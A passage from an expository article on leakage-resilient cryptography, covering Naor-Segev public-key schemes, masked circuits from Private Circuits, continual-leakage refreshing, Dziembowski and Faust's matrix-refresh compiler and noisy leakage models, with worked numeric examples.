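bits, which they can use as a one-time pad for a 352-bit message. They don't need to know which 512 bits leaked, or whether the leak consisted of key bits at all.

They have to pick the seed after the leakage, because an adversary who knew the seed in advance could choose a leakage function that runs the extractor and returns its output. The adversary would then learn the whole pad, since its 352 bits fit within the 512-bit leakage limit.

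### Many secret keys for one public key

Public-key encryption is harder because the adversary also sees the public key, which may determine the secret key completely. Naor and Segev solve this by having many secret keys correspond to the same public key. Their simplest scheme is a variant of ElGamal. The secret key is two random exponents *a* and *b*, and the public key is two group elements *g* and *h* together with *z* = *g*ᵃ*h*ᵇ.

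To encrypt, the sender picks a random *r* and a fresh seed, and applies the extractor to *z*ʳ. The sender uses the output as a one-time pad for the message, and sends the result along with *g*ʳ, *h*ʳ and the seed. The receiver recovers *z*ʳ by raising *g*ʳ to the power *a* and *h*ʳ to the power *b* and multiplying the results.

A small example, using the eleven powers of 2 modulo 23 with *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, shows how the redundancy works. The secret key (5, 1) gives *z* = 2⁵ × 3 = 96, which is 4 modulo 23. The secret key (2, 0) also gives 4, and so do nine others. If the sender picks *r* = 3, the ciphertext contains 2³ = 8 and 3³ = 27, which is 4 modulo 23. All eleven secret keys that give *z* = 4 turn these two numbers into 18.

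Suppose somebody makes a faulty ciphertext with two different exponents, such as 2³ = 8 and 3⁴ = 81, which is 12 modulo 23. The key (5, 1) turns it into 8, but the key (2, 0) turns it into 18. Each of the eleven keys gives a different result, so the public key no longer gives any information about the result.

The security proof changes the game in steps:

1. The challenger computes *z*ʳ from the secret key instead of from *r*. The value is the same, so the adversary's chances don't change.
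2. The challenger replaces *g*ʳ and *h*ʳ by a faulty pair with different exponents. Under the Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, no efficient adversary can notice. The challenger knows the secret key throughout, so it can answer every leakage question.
3. To somebody who knows only the public key, the receiver's result is now a uniformly random group element. If the group has *q* elements, its min-entropy is log₂ *q*. By the guessing lemma, λ bits of leakage leave at least log₂ *q* − λ.
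4. The extractor turns this into nearly uniform bits, which hide the message.

The two exponents together take up 2 log₂ *q* bits, so the scheme tolerates leakage of just under half the key when *q* is very large. The fraction is much smaller at practical sizes. In a group of about 2⁵¹² elements, the key is 1,024 bits long. If the message has 128 bits and the pad must be within 2⁻⁸⁰ of uniform, the permitted leakage is 512 − 160 − 128 = 224 bits, about 22% of the key.

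A generalisation uses more exponents. The public key still reveals only about one exponent's worth of information, so with ten exponents the permitted leakage approaches nine tenths of the key. In the version Naor and Segev designed for this, the ciphertext then has 90 group elements besides the seed and the masked message, compared with two in the simple scheme.

Akavia and colleagues had instead shown that an existing scheme by Oded Regev tolerates leakage. The scheme's security depends on the difficulty of solving linear equations modulo a number *q* when every equation contains a small random error. They proved that if part of the solution leaks, the equations still look like equations of the same kind with a shorter unknown solution. The shorter solution is the partly leaked solution multiplied by a random matrix, which acts as an extractor. With more leakage, security therefore depends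 on the difficulty of a smaller problem.

*Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* (Hazay, López-Alt and colleagues, 2014) constructs a leakage-resilient scheme from any public-key encryption scheme. The receiver publishes two public keys and keeps only one of the two secret keys, chosen by a coin toss. An honest sender encrypts the same random bit under both public keys. In the proof, the challenger instead encrypts opposite bits, so the bit the receiver recovers depends on the coin toss. Each pair of keys supplies only one unpredictable bit, so the basic version must store about *n* secret keys to tolerate *n* bits of leakage.

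| Scheme | Conditions | Leakage tolerated from a key of *L* bits |
|---|---|---|
| Regev's scheme (Akavia and colleagues) | Adversary chooses the function after seeing the public key | *L* divided by a power of log *L* |
| Variant of Regev's scheme (Akavia and colleagues) | Adversary chooses the function before seeing the public key | All but *k* bits, with a stronger assumption for smaller *k* |
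| Two exponents (Naor and Segev) | Adversary chooses the function after seeing the public key | Just under *L*/2 |
| Many exponents (Naor and Segev) | Same | A fraction that approaches 1 |
| Efficient variants of the Cramer-Shoup scheme (Naor and Segev) | Adversary can also have other ciphertexts decrypted | About *L*/4 if this stops before the challenge, *L*/6 if it continues |
| Any public-key scheme, improved version (Hazay and colleagues) | Adversary chooses the function after seeing the public key | A fraction of order (log *n*)/*s*, for original keys of *s* bits and security parameter *n* |

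The second row is less impressive than it looks. Naor and Segev found an efficient way to make *any* encryption scheme withstand almost complete leakage if the adversary has to choose the leakage function before seeing the public key. They suggest that this could be seen as evidence that the definition is deficient. The definition still covers the attack on memory chips, because what the chips leak depends on the hardware and not on the public key.

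### Other ways to state the limit

All these results limit the *length* of the leakage. Wichs (2011), in *Cryptographic Resilience to Continual Information Leakage*, prefers this measure because it is easy to work with. Two leaks of λ bits add up to one of 2λ bits. A length limit also covers a long recording if an efficient algorithm could compress the useful part into λ bits. But it excludes a noisy copy of the entire memory, like the one Halderman and colleagues obtained.

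Naor and Segev therefore also allow leakage of any length, provided that it lowers the min-entropy of the key by at most λ bits. Their proof still works because it used the length only to bound the loss of min-entropy. A power recording of a million numbers is acceptable if it makes the key only slightly easier to guess. Such limits can be hard to combine, though. If one probe picks up random interference and another picks up the key masked by the same interference, neither measurement alone reveals anything about the key, but together they determine it.

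A limit on min-entropy also excludes any leak that determines the key, even if nobody could compute the key from it. The value γˣ is such a leak, because only one exponent in the range produces it. Goldwasser's *Cryptography Without (Hardly Any) Secrets* describes an alternative, called auxiliary input, that permits any leakage from which the key is exponentially hard to compute. Wichs points out that this could help when several schemes use the same key and each is known not to reveal all of it. The first scheme secure in this sense, by Yevgeniy Dodis, Yael Tauman Kalai and Shachar Lovett, required a new hardness assumption. Auxiliary inputs also don't combine safely, because the left and right halves of a key may each be an acceptable leak but together reveal the whole key.

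A different limit suits a computer virus, which can send out a great deal of data before anybody finds it, but perhaps not hundreds of gigabytes. In the bounded retrieval model, the designer estimates the most that could leak and deliberately makes the secret key larger than that. Storage is cheap, but reading a key of many gigabytes for every message would be far too slow. Alwen and colleagues therefore require the honest user to read only a small part of the key each time, and the public key, messages and computation to stay about as small as in an ordinary scheme. The leakage can be of any kind, as long as the total does not exceed the designer's estimate.

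Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, start from the guessing itself. Their measure, maximal leakage, considers everything an adversary might want to know about a secret *X*, such as one bit of it, or a password derived from it. It is the largest factor by which observing *Y* can improve the chance of guessing any such thing, expressed in bits. When *X* and *Y* have finitely many possible values, the measure has a simple formula:

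$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Y) = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x \Pr[Y=y \mid X=x]$$

where *x* ranges over the values that the secret can actually take. If *Y* has at most 2^λ possible values, the sum has at most 2^λ terms, none greater than 1, so the maximal leakage is at most λ bits. This is the guessing lemma again. The formula also covers noise. For a reading of a single bit that is right 51% of the time, the sum is 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02, so the leakage is about 0.03 bits.

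Mutual information, the more familiar measure, is the average reduction in uncertainty about *X*, and it can be badly misleading here. Issa and colleagues cite an example, worked out here for a random 128-bit key. One device reveals the whole key if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise reveals only that it is not. Another always reveals the first 17 bits. The mutual information is about 16.2 bits for the first device and 17 for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. But an adversary can guess the key with probability at least 1/8 from the first device, and only 2⁻¹¹¹ from the second. By the formula, their maximal leakages are about 125 bits and 17 bits.

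Maximal leakage does not account for limits on the adversary's computing power, so by this measure γˣ leaks *x* completely. It is also hard to measure on a device that one doesn't understand, because the number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the least likely secret, which is 2⁻¹²⁸ for a random 128-bit key. In practice the designer would have to derive the limit on leakage from a model of the hardware.

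Wichs's main criticism of bounded leakage is that although a single measurement may reveal only a little, an adversary with prolonged access to a device can take as many as it likes. Most practical side-channel attacks eventually recover the entire key. No scheme can withstand this if its key never changes, and Akavia and colleagues suggest that the device would have to refresh its key periodically.

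## How can a device keep a secret if it never stops leaking?

A device can keep a secret despite constant leakage if it stores the secret in a random encoding and replaces the encoding before too much of it leaks. Cryptographers call this replacement a refresh. An adversary who gets a few bits about each of a million encodings then knows very little about any one of them. This is difficult to achieve because the device also has to compute with the encoded secret, and both the computation and the refresh leak.

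### Three shares of a bit

*Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) considers an attacker who puts fine metal needles on a chip's wires and reads the bits they carry. The attacker can watch any *t* wires during one clock cycle. This limit is plausible because each extra needle makes the equipment more expensive. The limit also lets the designer plan for how much a side channel will reveal without having to foresee which one somebody will discover next.

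To hide a bit *x*, the device picks two random bits *r*₁ and *r*₂ and computes *r*₃ = *x* ⊕ *r*₁ ⊕ *r*₂. Here ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The device then stores *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, called shares, instead of *x*.

| Secret bit | Possible shares, each with probability 1/4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

If you cover up any one position, the other two show 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each in both rows. So any two shares have the same distribution whether the secret is 0 or 1, and no amount of computing power can extract information about the secret from them, but all three together reveal it.

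The device must now compute without ever putting the shares back together. A NOT gate is easy, since flipping one share flips the secret. For an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b*, the answer is the exclusive or of all nine products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, and the device has to sort these into three output shares. The obvious way is to put the three products containing *a*₁ into the first share. But

$$a_1b_1 \oplus a_1b_2 \oplus a_1b_3 = a_1 \text{ AND } b$$

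so an attacker who reads a 1 on that wire knows that *b* is 1.

Ishai and colleagues use three new random bits, *z*₁₂, *z*₁₃ and *z*₂₃, to mask the products. For each pair *i* < *j* the device computes

$$z_{ji} = (z_{ij} \oplus a_ib_j) \oplus a_jb_i$$

and each output share is

$$c_i = a_ib_i \oplus \bigoplus_{j \neq i} z_{ij}$$

Each random bit enters the output shares twice, once through *z*ᵢⱼ and once through *z*ⱼᵢ, so it cancels when somebody combines them.

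For example, let *a* = 1 with shares (0, 1, 0) and *b* = 1 with shares (1, 1, 1). Suppose the random bits are *z*₁₂ = 1, *z*₁₃ = 0 and *z*₂₃ = 1. Then:

- *z*₂₁ = (1 ⊕ 0) ⊕ 1 = 0
- *z*₃₁ = (0 ⊕ 0) ⊕ 0 = 0
- *z*₃₂ = (1 ⊕ 1) ⊕ 0 = 0
- *c*₁ = 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1
- *c*₂ = 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0
- *c*₃ = 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 0

The output shares are (1, 0, 0), which encode 1, as they should.

One needle reveals nothing about *a* or *b* if someone who knows neither could fake its reading. To fake the reading of a wire carrying *a*₁*b*₂, they would need the first and second shares of both *a* and *b*. For most other wires, including the output shares, one share of each input is enough, because the remaining terms contain random bits that the attacker hasn't seen. The faker therefore never needs more than two of the three shares of each input, and two shares are just random bits. They could choose those bits at random and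 get readings with exactly the right distribution without knowing *a* or *b*.

With *t* needles, the forger needs at most 2*t* shares, so 2*t* + 1 shares protect the secret. (Ishai and colleagues mention a small change to the gate that reduces this to *t* + 1.) The number of gates and random bits grows with the square of *t*. Against five needles, one AND gate becomes 121 AND gates and 220 exclusive-or gates, plus 55 random bits. Many cryptographic algorithms need only 1,000 to 10,000 gates in hardware, so Ishai and colleagues thought this was practical, though they left the detailed performance analysis to others. For large *t*, they have a more efficient construction that replaces each wire with many. One wire, in a random position, carries the bit and the rest carry a blank symbol, so most needles read only a blank.

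### A key that stays in memory

A smart card uses the same key thousands of times, and the attacker can move the needles between runs. If the key's shares never changed, an attacker with one needle could read all three in three runs.

Ishai and colleagues therefore have the chip write its memory back in new shares at the end of every run. The AND gate already produces new shares, because its output depends on new random bits. If a stored bit hasn't passed through an AND gate, the chip can AND it with itself. The stored shares have to withstand 2*t* needles instead of *t*, because the attacker can read *t* of them when one run writes them and *t* more when the next run reads them.

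Over a million runs, the attacker can read *t* million bits and still learn nothing about the key. To make "nothing" precise, the definition requires a simulator, an algorithm that sees only the chip's ordinary inputs and outputs and must produce readings for the probed wires with the same distribution as the real ones. The coin-tossing forger is the main part of this simulator. If a simulator exists, the attacker could use it to generate such readings without probing the chip, and so learns nothing extra from probing.

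### A limit for each period

A probing needle reads one wire, but the current a chip draws depends on many wires at once. The leakage functions in the bounded leakage model cover such measurements. Continual leakage extends this model by allowing λ bits of leakage in each period, with no limit on the total.

In 2008, Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak designed a stream cipher for devices that leak continually, in which the attacker learns the output of one leakage function per block. According to Goldwasser and Rothblum, the length of each output can be only about the logarithm of the security parameter, unless one makes a stronger assumption about the underlying hard problem.

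The cipher also depends on the axiom that only computation leaks. Once it has its key, everything it will do is determined. Suppose its memory holds 256 bits and a leakage function could read all of them. During the first block, the function could work out what the memory will contain at block 1,000 and leak the first bit of that. During the second block it could leak the second bit, and so on. After 256 blocks, the adversary would have all 256 bits and could predict all the output from block 1,000 onwards, despite receiving only one bit per block. Dziembowski and Pietrzak prevent this by dividing the memory into parts that leak separately, because a function that reads only the part in use can't run the cipher forward.

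If any part of the memory can leak, the device needs new randomness for every update, so that its current state doesn't determine its later ones. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* and *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*, both from 2010, describe schemes that randomly change the secret key in each period while keeping the public key the same.

Such an update can fail to protect a scheme in which one public key has many secret keys. Take Naor and Segev's variant of ElGamal with the powers of 2 modulo 23, where *g* = 2, *h* = 3, and the secret keys (2, 0) and (5, 1) have the same public key. The device could refresh its key by adding a random multiple of (3, 1) modulo 11, which leaves the public key unchanged because 2³ × 3 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23. But the device would have to store (3, 1), from which a leakage function can calculate that 3 is 2⁸ modulo 23. For every key (*a*,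 *b*) the device might use, *a* + 8*b* is 2 modulo 11. Refreshing never changes this number, so the adversary can leak it one bit per period. Once the adversary has the number, it knows that (2, 0) is a valid key and can read everything. A scheme for continual leakage has to ensure that no efficient leakage function can compute a constant of this kind.

The update is another weak point, because an adversary who saw both the old key and all the new randomness could calculate the new key. Goldwasser and Rothblum note that *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* assumes that the internal randomness does not leak during parts of the computation, and that *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* allows only very limited leakage from it.

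### Protecting any program

The stream cipher and the 2010 schemes each do a particular job. A circuit compiler is more ambitious: it turns any program into an equivalent one that withstands leakage. In Goldwasser and Rothblum's version, the program is a circuit *C*(*y*, *x*) with a secret *y* and a public input *x*, and the attack goes as follows:

1. Before any leakage starts, the compiler turns *C* and *y* into a device with an encoded internal state.
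2. The adversary chooses an input *x*₁. The device computes *C*(*y*, *x*₁) in small steps, and the adversary picks a leakage function for each.
3. The adversary sees the output, chooses *x*₂, and carries on like this for as long as it wants.

The compiler is secure if there is an efficient simulator, Sim, such that

$$\text{View} \approx \text{Sim}\big(x_1,\ C(y,x_1),\ x_2,\ C(y,x_2),\ \ldots\big)$$

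where View is everything the adversary saw, and ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. In other words, the leaking device is no more useful to the adversary than a sealed box that only answers queries, and one could try to restate this comparison for an implementation and its ideal agent.

The compiler's guarantee is stronger than those for bounded leakage or for the 2010 encryption schemes. Suppose *C* is a decryption program, and the adversary already has a ciphertext it wants to read. The adversary isn't allowed to submit that ciphertext, but it can ask the device to decrypt others and measure the device while it works. The earlier definitions exclude this case, but the compiler's definition covers it because the simulator never has the decryption key.

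Goldwasser and Rothblum meet the definition by encrypting the value on every wire, using a scheme based on Naor and Segev's. The device refreshes the encryption keys often enough that it uses each one in only a constant number of steps. At every step, the adversary may learn a number of bits equal to a constant fraction of the security parameter, so the total leakage can grow with the length of the computation. But their 2010 compiler requires an additional small hardware component that produces new encryptions of 0 or of random bits and leaks nothing from its interior. This component uses only public keys, so it would never handle the secret.

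### Why one bit can be too many

No compiler can protect every program against leakage functions that read the whole state, even if each function returns a single bit. Dziembowski and Faust (2026), in *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing*, derive this from a theorem that perfect program obfuscation is impossible. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that people who have the code can learn only what they could learn by running it.

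A simplified example gives the idea. Imagine a program that contains two long random passwords, α and β, and a secret bit *b*. It follows three rules:

- If the input is α, it outputs β.
- If the input is itself a program, it runs that program on α, and outputs *b* if the result is β.
- Otherwise it outputs 0.

Someone who can only send inputs to this program will never find *b*, because they would have to guess a password or write a program that returns β without knowing β. But anyone with a working copy can feed the copy to itself. The copy turns α into β, so the program outputs *b*. Scrambling the code doesn't help, since a scrambled copy still turns α into β.

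A device that runs this program must contain a working copy of it in some form. A leakage function that can read the entire state can run the copy inside the device, with the copy itself as input, and return *b*. The adversary then has a bit that no simulator could have found from inputs and outputs. So there are programs that no compiler can protect against this one-bit leak. The example is contrived, and particular tasks can be easier to protect. The 2010 schemes survive leakage from the entire memory because they only have to protect encryption or signatures, and only under a weaker definition of security.

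Compiler designers therefore restrict which functions the adversary may use. Ishai and colleagues let it read individual wires. Goldwasser and Rothblum let it use any efficient function with a short output, but only on the data from one step. Others allow functions of all the data, but only very simple ones, such as those a circuit of fixed depth can compute.

### When the ideal system leaks too

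Even with such restrictions, the simulator can't reproduce every leak. If a secret input arrives at the chip unencoded, an attacker can read it with a needle on the input wire, whatever the chip does afterwards. For programs with secret inputs, Ishai and colleagues had to assume an encoder and a decoder that nobody can probe.

Leakage tolerance is a weaker goal that avoids this assumption. When the adversary applies a leakage function to the real device, the simulator may apply a function of the same class to the inputs and outputs of the ideal system. The real device therefore reveals no more than the same kind of leak from the ideal system would. Yuval Ishai and Yifan Song have built such circuits for a few simple kinds of leakage. In one of them, the adversary picks any set of wires and learns whether an odd number of them carry a 1. The simulator must produce that answer by learning only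 whether an odd number of bits are 1 in some set of input and output bits.

A leakage-tolerant implementation makes leakage no worse than it would be in the ideal system, but the ideal system may be fragile too. The one-time pad, for example, stays fragile however carefully someone builds the device that uses it.

### Two halves and a matrix

Goldwasser and Rothblum published a later compiler that does without the leak-free component, but Dziembowski and Faust report gaps in its proof. They offer a simpler construction instead. The device has a left half and a right half, each of which leaks separately. (Whether parts of a real chip do this is a matter for measurement.) This arrangement is called a split state. The left half stores a row ℓ of *n* bits and the right half stores a column *r* of *n* bits, and the secret bit is their inner product:

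$$s = \ell \cdot r = \ell_1r_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus \ell_nr_n$$

For example, ℓ = (1, 0, 1) and *r* = (1, 1, 0) encode the bit 1, which is their inner product. The adversary can learn the output of any function of ℓ and any function of *r*, as long as both outputs are short. The secret stays hidden as long as each half remains unpredictable enough, because the inner product is a good extractor for two independent sources.

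The two halves could refresh this encoding by adding random vectors that don't change the inner product. The left half picks a random *x* with ℓ · *x* = 0 and sends it to the right half, which replaces *r* with *r* + *x*. The right half then does the same for ℓ, using a vector *y*. Dziembowski and Faust had shown in earlier work that an adversary can recover the secret despite this refresh. The adversary keeps a running total of the first *k* terms of the inner product. A refresh changes the total by the first *k* terms of ℓ · *x*, which the left half can calculate, and the first *k* terms of *y* · (*r* + *x*), which the right half can calculate. The adversary can therefore update the total with one leaked bit from each half. A second bit from each half reveals the next coordinate of ℓ and *r*, which extends the total to *k* + 1 terms. After *n* refreshes, the total includes all *n* terms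 and so equals the secret.

Earlier designs prevented this with another leak-free component, which gave each half its random vector without showing it to the other. The new refresh needs no such component. The left half picks a random invertible *n*-by-*n* matrix *M* of bits and sends it to the right half. Then the two halves update their shares:

$$\ell \to \ell M, \qquad r \to M^{-1}r$$

They erase *M* and the old shares. The secret stays the same because *M* and *M*⁻¹ cancel in the inner product. For example, if the shares above are refreshed using the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the new left share is the sum of the first and third rows, (1, 1, 1), and the new right share is (0, 1, 0). Their inner product is still 1.

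If nobody observes the refresh, the new pair is a uniformly random encoding of the same bit, whatever the old pair was. But the adversary does observe it, and its leakage functions on both sides can take all of *M* as input, which was the main obstacle to a proof. For one fixed *M*, the old shares that produce a particular pair of outputs form a "rectangle", which contains every pairing of a left share from one set with a right share from another. On a large rectangle, the inner product is 0 almost as often as it is 1, so the outputs reveal very little about the bit. But averaging over all the matrices that could connect the old and new shares generally does not produce a rectangle.

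Dziembowski and Faust prove that this average is close to a weighted sum of products, each product being a function of the left shares times a function of the right shares, and that the total weight is small. The argument for rectangles works for such a sum. They then compare a device that stores 0 with one that stores 1 by changing the bit in one successive encoding at a time. Each change has a small effect on what the adversary sees, and the effects add up to

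$$\delta \le C \cdot T \cdot 2^{6\lambda - n/9}$$

Here *T* is the number of refreshes, λ is the number of bits that each half leaks per refresh, and *C* is a constant. The distance δ is the largest difference between the two devices in the probability that a test on the complete leakage record outputs 1. The bound holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

The 6λ arises because each refresh has 2^(2λ) possible pairs of answers, and the proof has to go through the answers of up to three neighbouring refreshes. If λ is a fraction α of *n*, the exponent is negative when 6α < 1/9, or α < 1/54. Each half can leak almost 1.9% of its share at every refresh. The authors' older refresh tolerated about 15%, but it worked over fields larger than single bits and needed the leak-free component. The authors don't know whether the lower tolerance comes from the new refresh or only from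 their analysis of it.

### From storage to computation, and the bill

Dziembowski and Faust run programs by building every gate from NAND, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. Each half multiplies every coordinate of its share of one input by every coordinate of its share of the other, then appends a 1. The resulting vectors have *n*² + 1 bits, and their inner product is the NAND of the two inputs. The device refreshes this long encoding with a matrix of matching size, then shortens it to *n* bits with a second random matrix.

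The device can't skip the refresh, even though the shortening also uses new randomness. The right half needs the second matrix, whose rows can be combined to give the left half's long vector. Without a refresh, this vector would typically be the only combination that has the form of a list of products. A leakage function on the right could therefore find the vector, recover the left half's original shares from it, and leak an input of the gate in one bit.

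For *S* operations in total, the difference between the real and the simulated view is at most

$$C \cdot S \cdot 2^{18\lambda - n/27}$$

and the tolerated fraction falls to 1/486, or about 0.2% of a share per operation. The simulator is very simple. It runs the protected program with all the secret inputs set to 0, lets the adversary measure that, and reports the output of the real program at the end. The components that encode the secret at the start and decode the outputs must not leak at all. The two halves also need a private channel, and they must be able to erase data permanently.

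Suppose each half leaks only one bit per operation, the device performs 2³⁰ operations (about a billion), and the error should be at most 2⁻⁸⁰. If *C* is ignored, the refresh needs

$$n \ge 9 \times (80 + 30 + 6) = 1{,}044$$

bits in each share, and the compiler needs

$$n \ge 27 \times (80 + 30 + 18) = 3{,}456$$

A refresh matrix for the stored secret is then about 136 kilobytes, which is large for a single bit but feasible. The compiler's matrix is impractical, because it has nearly 12 million rows and as many columns, or about 18 terabytes, and the device needs a new one for every gate. The true figures may be worse, because the proof leaves the size of *C* unspecified. If *C* were 2²⁰, the shares would have to be 180 bits longer for the refresh and 540 bits longer for the compiler.

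The proof requires these lengths, but no known attack shows that shorter shares would fail. Dziembowski and Faust say they kept their constants conservative to simplify the estimates. They prove that computation under continual leakage is possible without leak-free parts inside it, and that the share length needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of operations.

### A false claim and a machine-checked proof

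The problem Dziembowski and Faust found in Goldwasser and Rothblum's later compiler is in the 2015 journal version. An auxiliary claim there concerns a secret key vector and a matrix whose columns are all orthogonal to it. The claim is roughly that if the pair is unpredictable enough, an adversary who gets a little leakage from each can't distinguish the pair from an independently chosen key and matrix, even after receiving the whole key.

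The counterexample copies one bit of the key into one entry of the matrix, which makes the pair hardly any easier to guess. The adversary leaks that entry, waits for the key and compares the two bits. They always agree in this pair, but only half the time in an independent one. For a key of 1,000 bits, the claimed distance between the two cases is below 10⁻¹², but the actual distance is 1/2. Dziembowski and Faust also list mistakes in the printed procedures, including a procedure that computes a refreshed key and then returns the old one.

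This is not an attack on the compiler, since nobody has shown that an honestly initialised device would ever reach such a state. Dziembowski and Faust wrote to Goldwasser and Rothblum, who confirmed the gap and said they had known about it for some time and had a fix they had not yet published.

Dziembowski and Faust came up with the idea of using a matrix themselves, but they developed the new security proofs with help from AI systems. The first version of the proofs came from an exchange with ChatGPT 6.0 on September 5, 2026, after earlier versions of ChatGPT had failed. ChatGPT also helped find the errors in the 2015 paper and translated the new arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The Lean version covers the refreshing bound and the compiler, under some simplifying assumptions, for adversaries that make no random choices. A short averaging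 argument extends the result to adversaries that do, but it has not been formalized in Lean.

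## Did the leakage models describe real devices?

The early leakage models described real devices poorly, and engineers soon objected. A theorem that assumes at most λ bits leak is useful for a chip only if somebody can check that limit. Later models limit how informative the leakage is rather than its length, and a laboratory can at least try to measure that. Cryptographers proved that many of the older theorems carry over to these models. But real chips also violated assumptions about where leakage comes from.

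### A trace with millions of samples

In *The Mother of All Leakages*, Brian, Faonio and colleagues put a typical trace (a recording of a chip's power consumption) at several megabytes for the AES cipher. An AES key has at most 256 bits, so limiting leakage to fewer bits than the key excludes practically every real measurement. In *Leakage Resilient Cryptography*, Standaert (2011) called this limit "completely unrealistic" and added that a leak may contain gigabits of data and still be difficult to exploit.

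One could reply that only the useful part of the trace counts. Dziembowski and Pietrzak formalized this for their 2008 stream cipher with a condition called pseudoentropy. An efficient adversary who has seen the leakage must be unable to distinguish the *n*-bit key from a random value that has *n* − λ bits of min-entropy.

Standaert's counterexample is a device that leaks the first 8 bits of the key and a hash of the whole key (a fingerprint that is easy to compute but hard to reverse). Finding a 128-bit key from this still means searching through 2¹²⁰ possibilities. But anyone with a candidate key can hash it and compare, so no substitute could pass for the real key, and the pseudoentropy is zero. He thinks this resembles a practical attack, in which the attacker can predict the effect of 8 key bits and the effect of the others looks like noise. The condition therefore fails for devices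 that may still be hard to attack. In a later overview, *Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography*, Standaert also says it is unclear how a hardware engineer could estimate λ.

He has a similar complaint about limits on the complexity of the leakage function. If the function can be any efficient algorithm, it can run a cipher forward and leak bits of a future key, which no chip does. If it can only be a very simple circuit, it can't describe how neighbouring wires affect each other. Physical leakage is complex in one sense and simple in another, because simulating the power consumption of one AES encryption takes far more computation than the encryption itself, but a measurement gives the answer immediately.

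These faults can mislead a designer. Standaert compared Dziembowski and Pietrzak's cipher with a later one by Pietrzak, which has weaker proven bounds. In his simulation of a small 8-bit device, the first cipher's randomness extractor handled each secret byte in 128 operations that an attacker could exploit, compared with two for AES. The cipher with the better bounds was therefore easier to attack. This doesn't contradict either theorem, because both assume λ bits of leakage per step, and an extractor may leak much more per step than AES does.

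A per-run limit can also fail to account for how often an attacker may repeat a run. A generator that replaces its key after every use gives the attacker one noisy measurement per key. A function with a fixed key can be run on the same input repeatedly, so the attacker can measure it a thousand times and average out the noise. Designers had protected such functions by allowing each internal key only a few different inputs, with proofs much like those for generators. But Standaert and colleagues found that powerful attacks on the functions remained possible, while the generators gave good protection.

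The bounds were often too weak to use for choosing a key length. Standaert cites proofs in which a component's error ε becomes ε^(1/12) for the whole construction. If ε is 2⁻⁸⁰, then ε^(1/12) is about 1%.

### Counting noise instead of bits

In 1999, before any of these models, Suresh Chari and colleagues proposed a model of noisy leakage. They split a secret bit into shares and assumed that the attacker sees every share with random noise added. The number of measurements needed to recover the bit then grows exponentially with the number of shares.

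Suppose each reading of a share is right 51% of the time. With one share, the majority of 22,500 readings is almost certainly right. With two shares, the attacker has to combine a reading of each, and the result is right only 50.02% of the time. To be equally confident, the attacker needs about 56 million pairs of readings with two shares and about 140 billion triples with three.

Chari and colleagues considered only stored shares, not the computation on them. In 2013, Emmanuel Prouff and Matthieu Rivain extended the analysis to a whole cipher and allowed many kinds of noise. In *Unifying Leakage Models*, Duc, Dziembowski and Faust list the drawbacks of Prouff and Rivain's proof: it required a leak-free component to refresh the shares, and it didn't cover an attacker who knows the messages or ciphertexts.

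Duc and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2014 by reducing noisy leakage to the needles of *Private Circuits*. They measure noise by how much a reading changes what the attacker should believe. If *X* is a uniformly random value on a wire, a leakage function is δ-noisy when

$$\delta = \Delta\big(X;\ X \mid \text{Noise}(X)\big)$$

where Δ is the statistical distance, the greatest advantage that any test has in telling two distributions apart, here averaged over the possible readings. A *small* δ means a lot of noise. The reading that is right 51% of the time has δ = 0.01.

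The proof goes from noise to needles in three steps.

In the random probing model, the attacker learns a wire's exact value with probability ε and otherwise learns nothing. A simulator with this kind of access can reproduce any δ-noisy reading, with ε no greater than δ times the number of values the wire can take. For the reading that is right 51% of the time, ε is 0.02. The simulator receives the true bit with probability 0.02 and reports it; otherwise, it reports the result of a fair coin toss. Its report is right with probability 0.02 + 0.49 = 0.51, the same as the real reading.

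In general, the simulator has to find the part of the reading's distribution that doesn't depend on the wire. For every possible reading *y*, let π(*y*) be its smallest probability over all the values *x* that the wire might carry. Then

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \sum_y \pi(y)$$

and the simulator needs the true value only for what is left over.

**Random leakage can be treated as a fixed number of probes.** A gadget, the protected version of a gate, has at most 7*d*² + 4*d* wires with *d* shares. Duc and colleagues require enough noise that random leakage reveals *d*/4 of these wires on average. Because each wire leaks independently, the chance that *d*/2 or more are revealed is at most *e*^(−*d*/12).

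**The old theorem does the rest.** Ishai and colleagues had proved that fewer than *d*/2 needles in each gadget reveal nothing, provided that the circuit refreshes its shares often enough. So for a circuit with |Γ| gates, working on values from a set F of size |F|, the noisy readings are useless except with probability |Γ|*e*^(−*d*/12), provided that

$$\delta \le \frac{1}{(28d+16)\,|F|}$$

Engineers preferred the noisy leakage model because it resembled their measurements, while theorists preferred the probing model because its proofs are simple. After this result, a designer could prove a circuit secure against probing, and the proof would also cover noisy leakage.

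The requirements were still discouraging. A circuit that works on bytes, has 10,000 gates and should fail with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰ needs 776 shares, and δ has to be below about one in 5.6 million. Duc and colleagues acknowledge that their result gives no meaningful bound for two, three or four shares. The noise on different operations also has to be independent. In a talk on the paper, also titled *Unifying Leakage Models*, Faust listed removing the independence assumption and estimating the noise parameter in practice as open problems.

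### Turning megabytes back into bits

Noise also helps extend the bounded-leakage theorems to longer leakage. Naor and Segev had already allowed leakage of any length if it lowers the key's min-entropy by at most λ bits, but only for their own schemes. Brian and colleagues showed that, with some exceptions, one short leak is enough to simulate this kind of noisy leakage in general.

Take a random 128-bit key and suppose that no possible trace, however long, lowers its min-entropy by more than 10 bits. By Bayes' rule, no trace is more than 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely with the real key as it is on average over all keys. A simulator can then imitate the leak:

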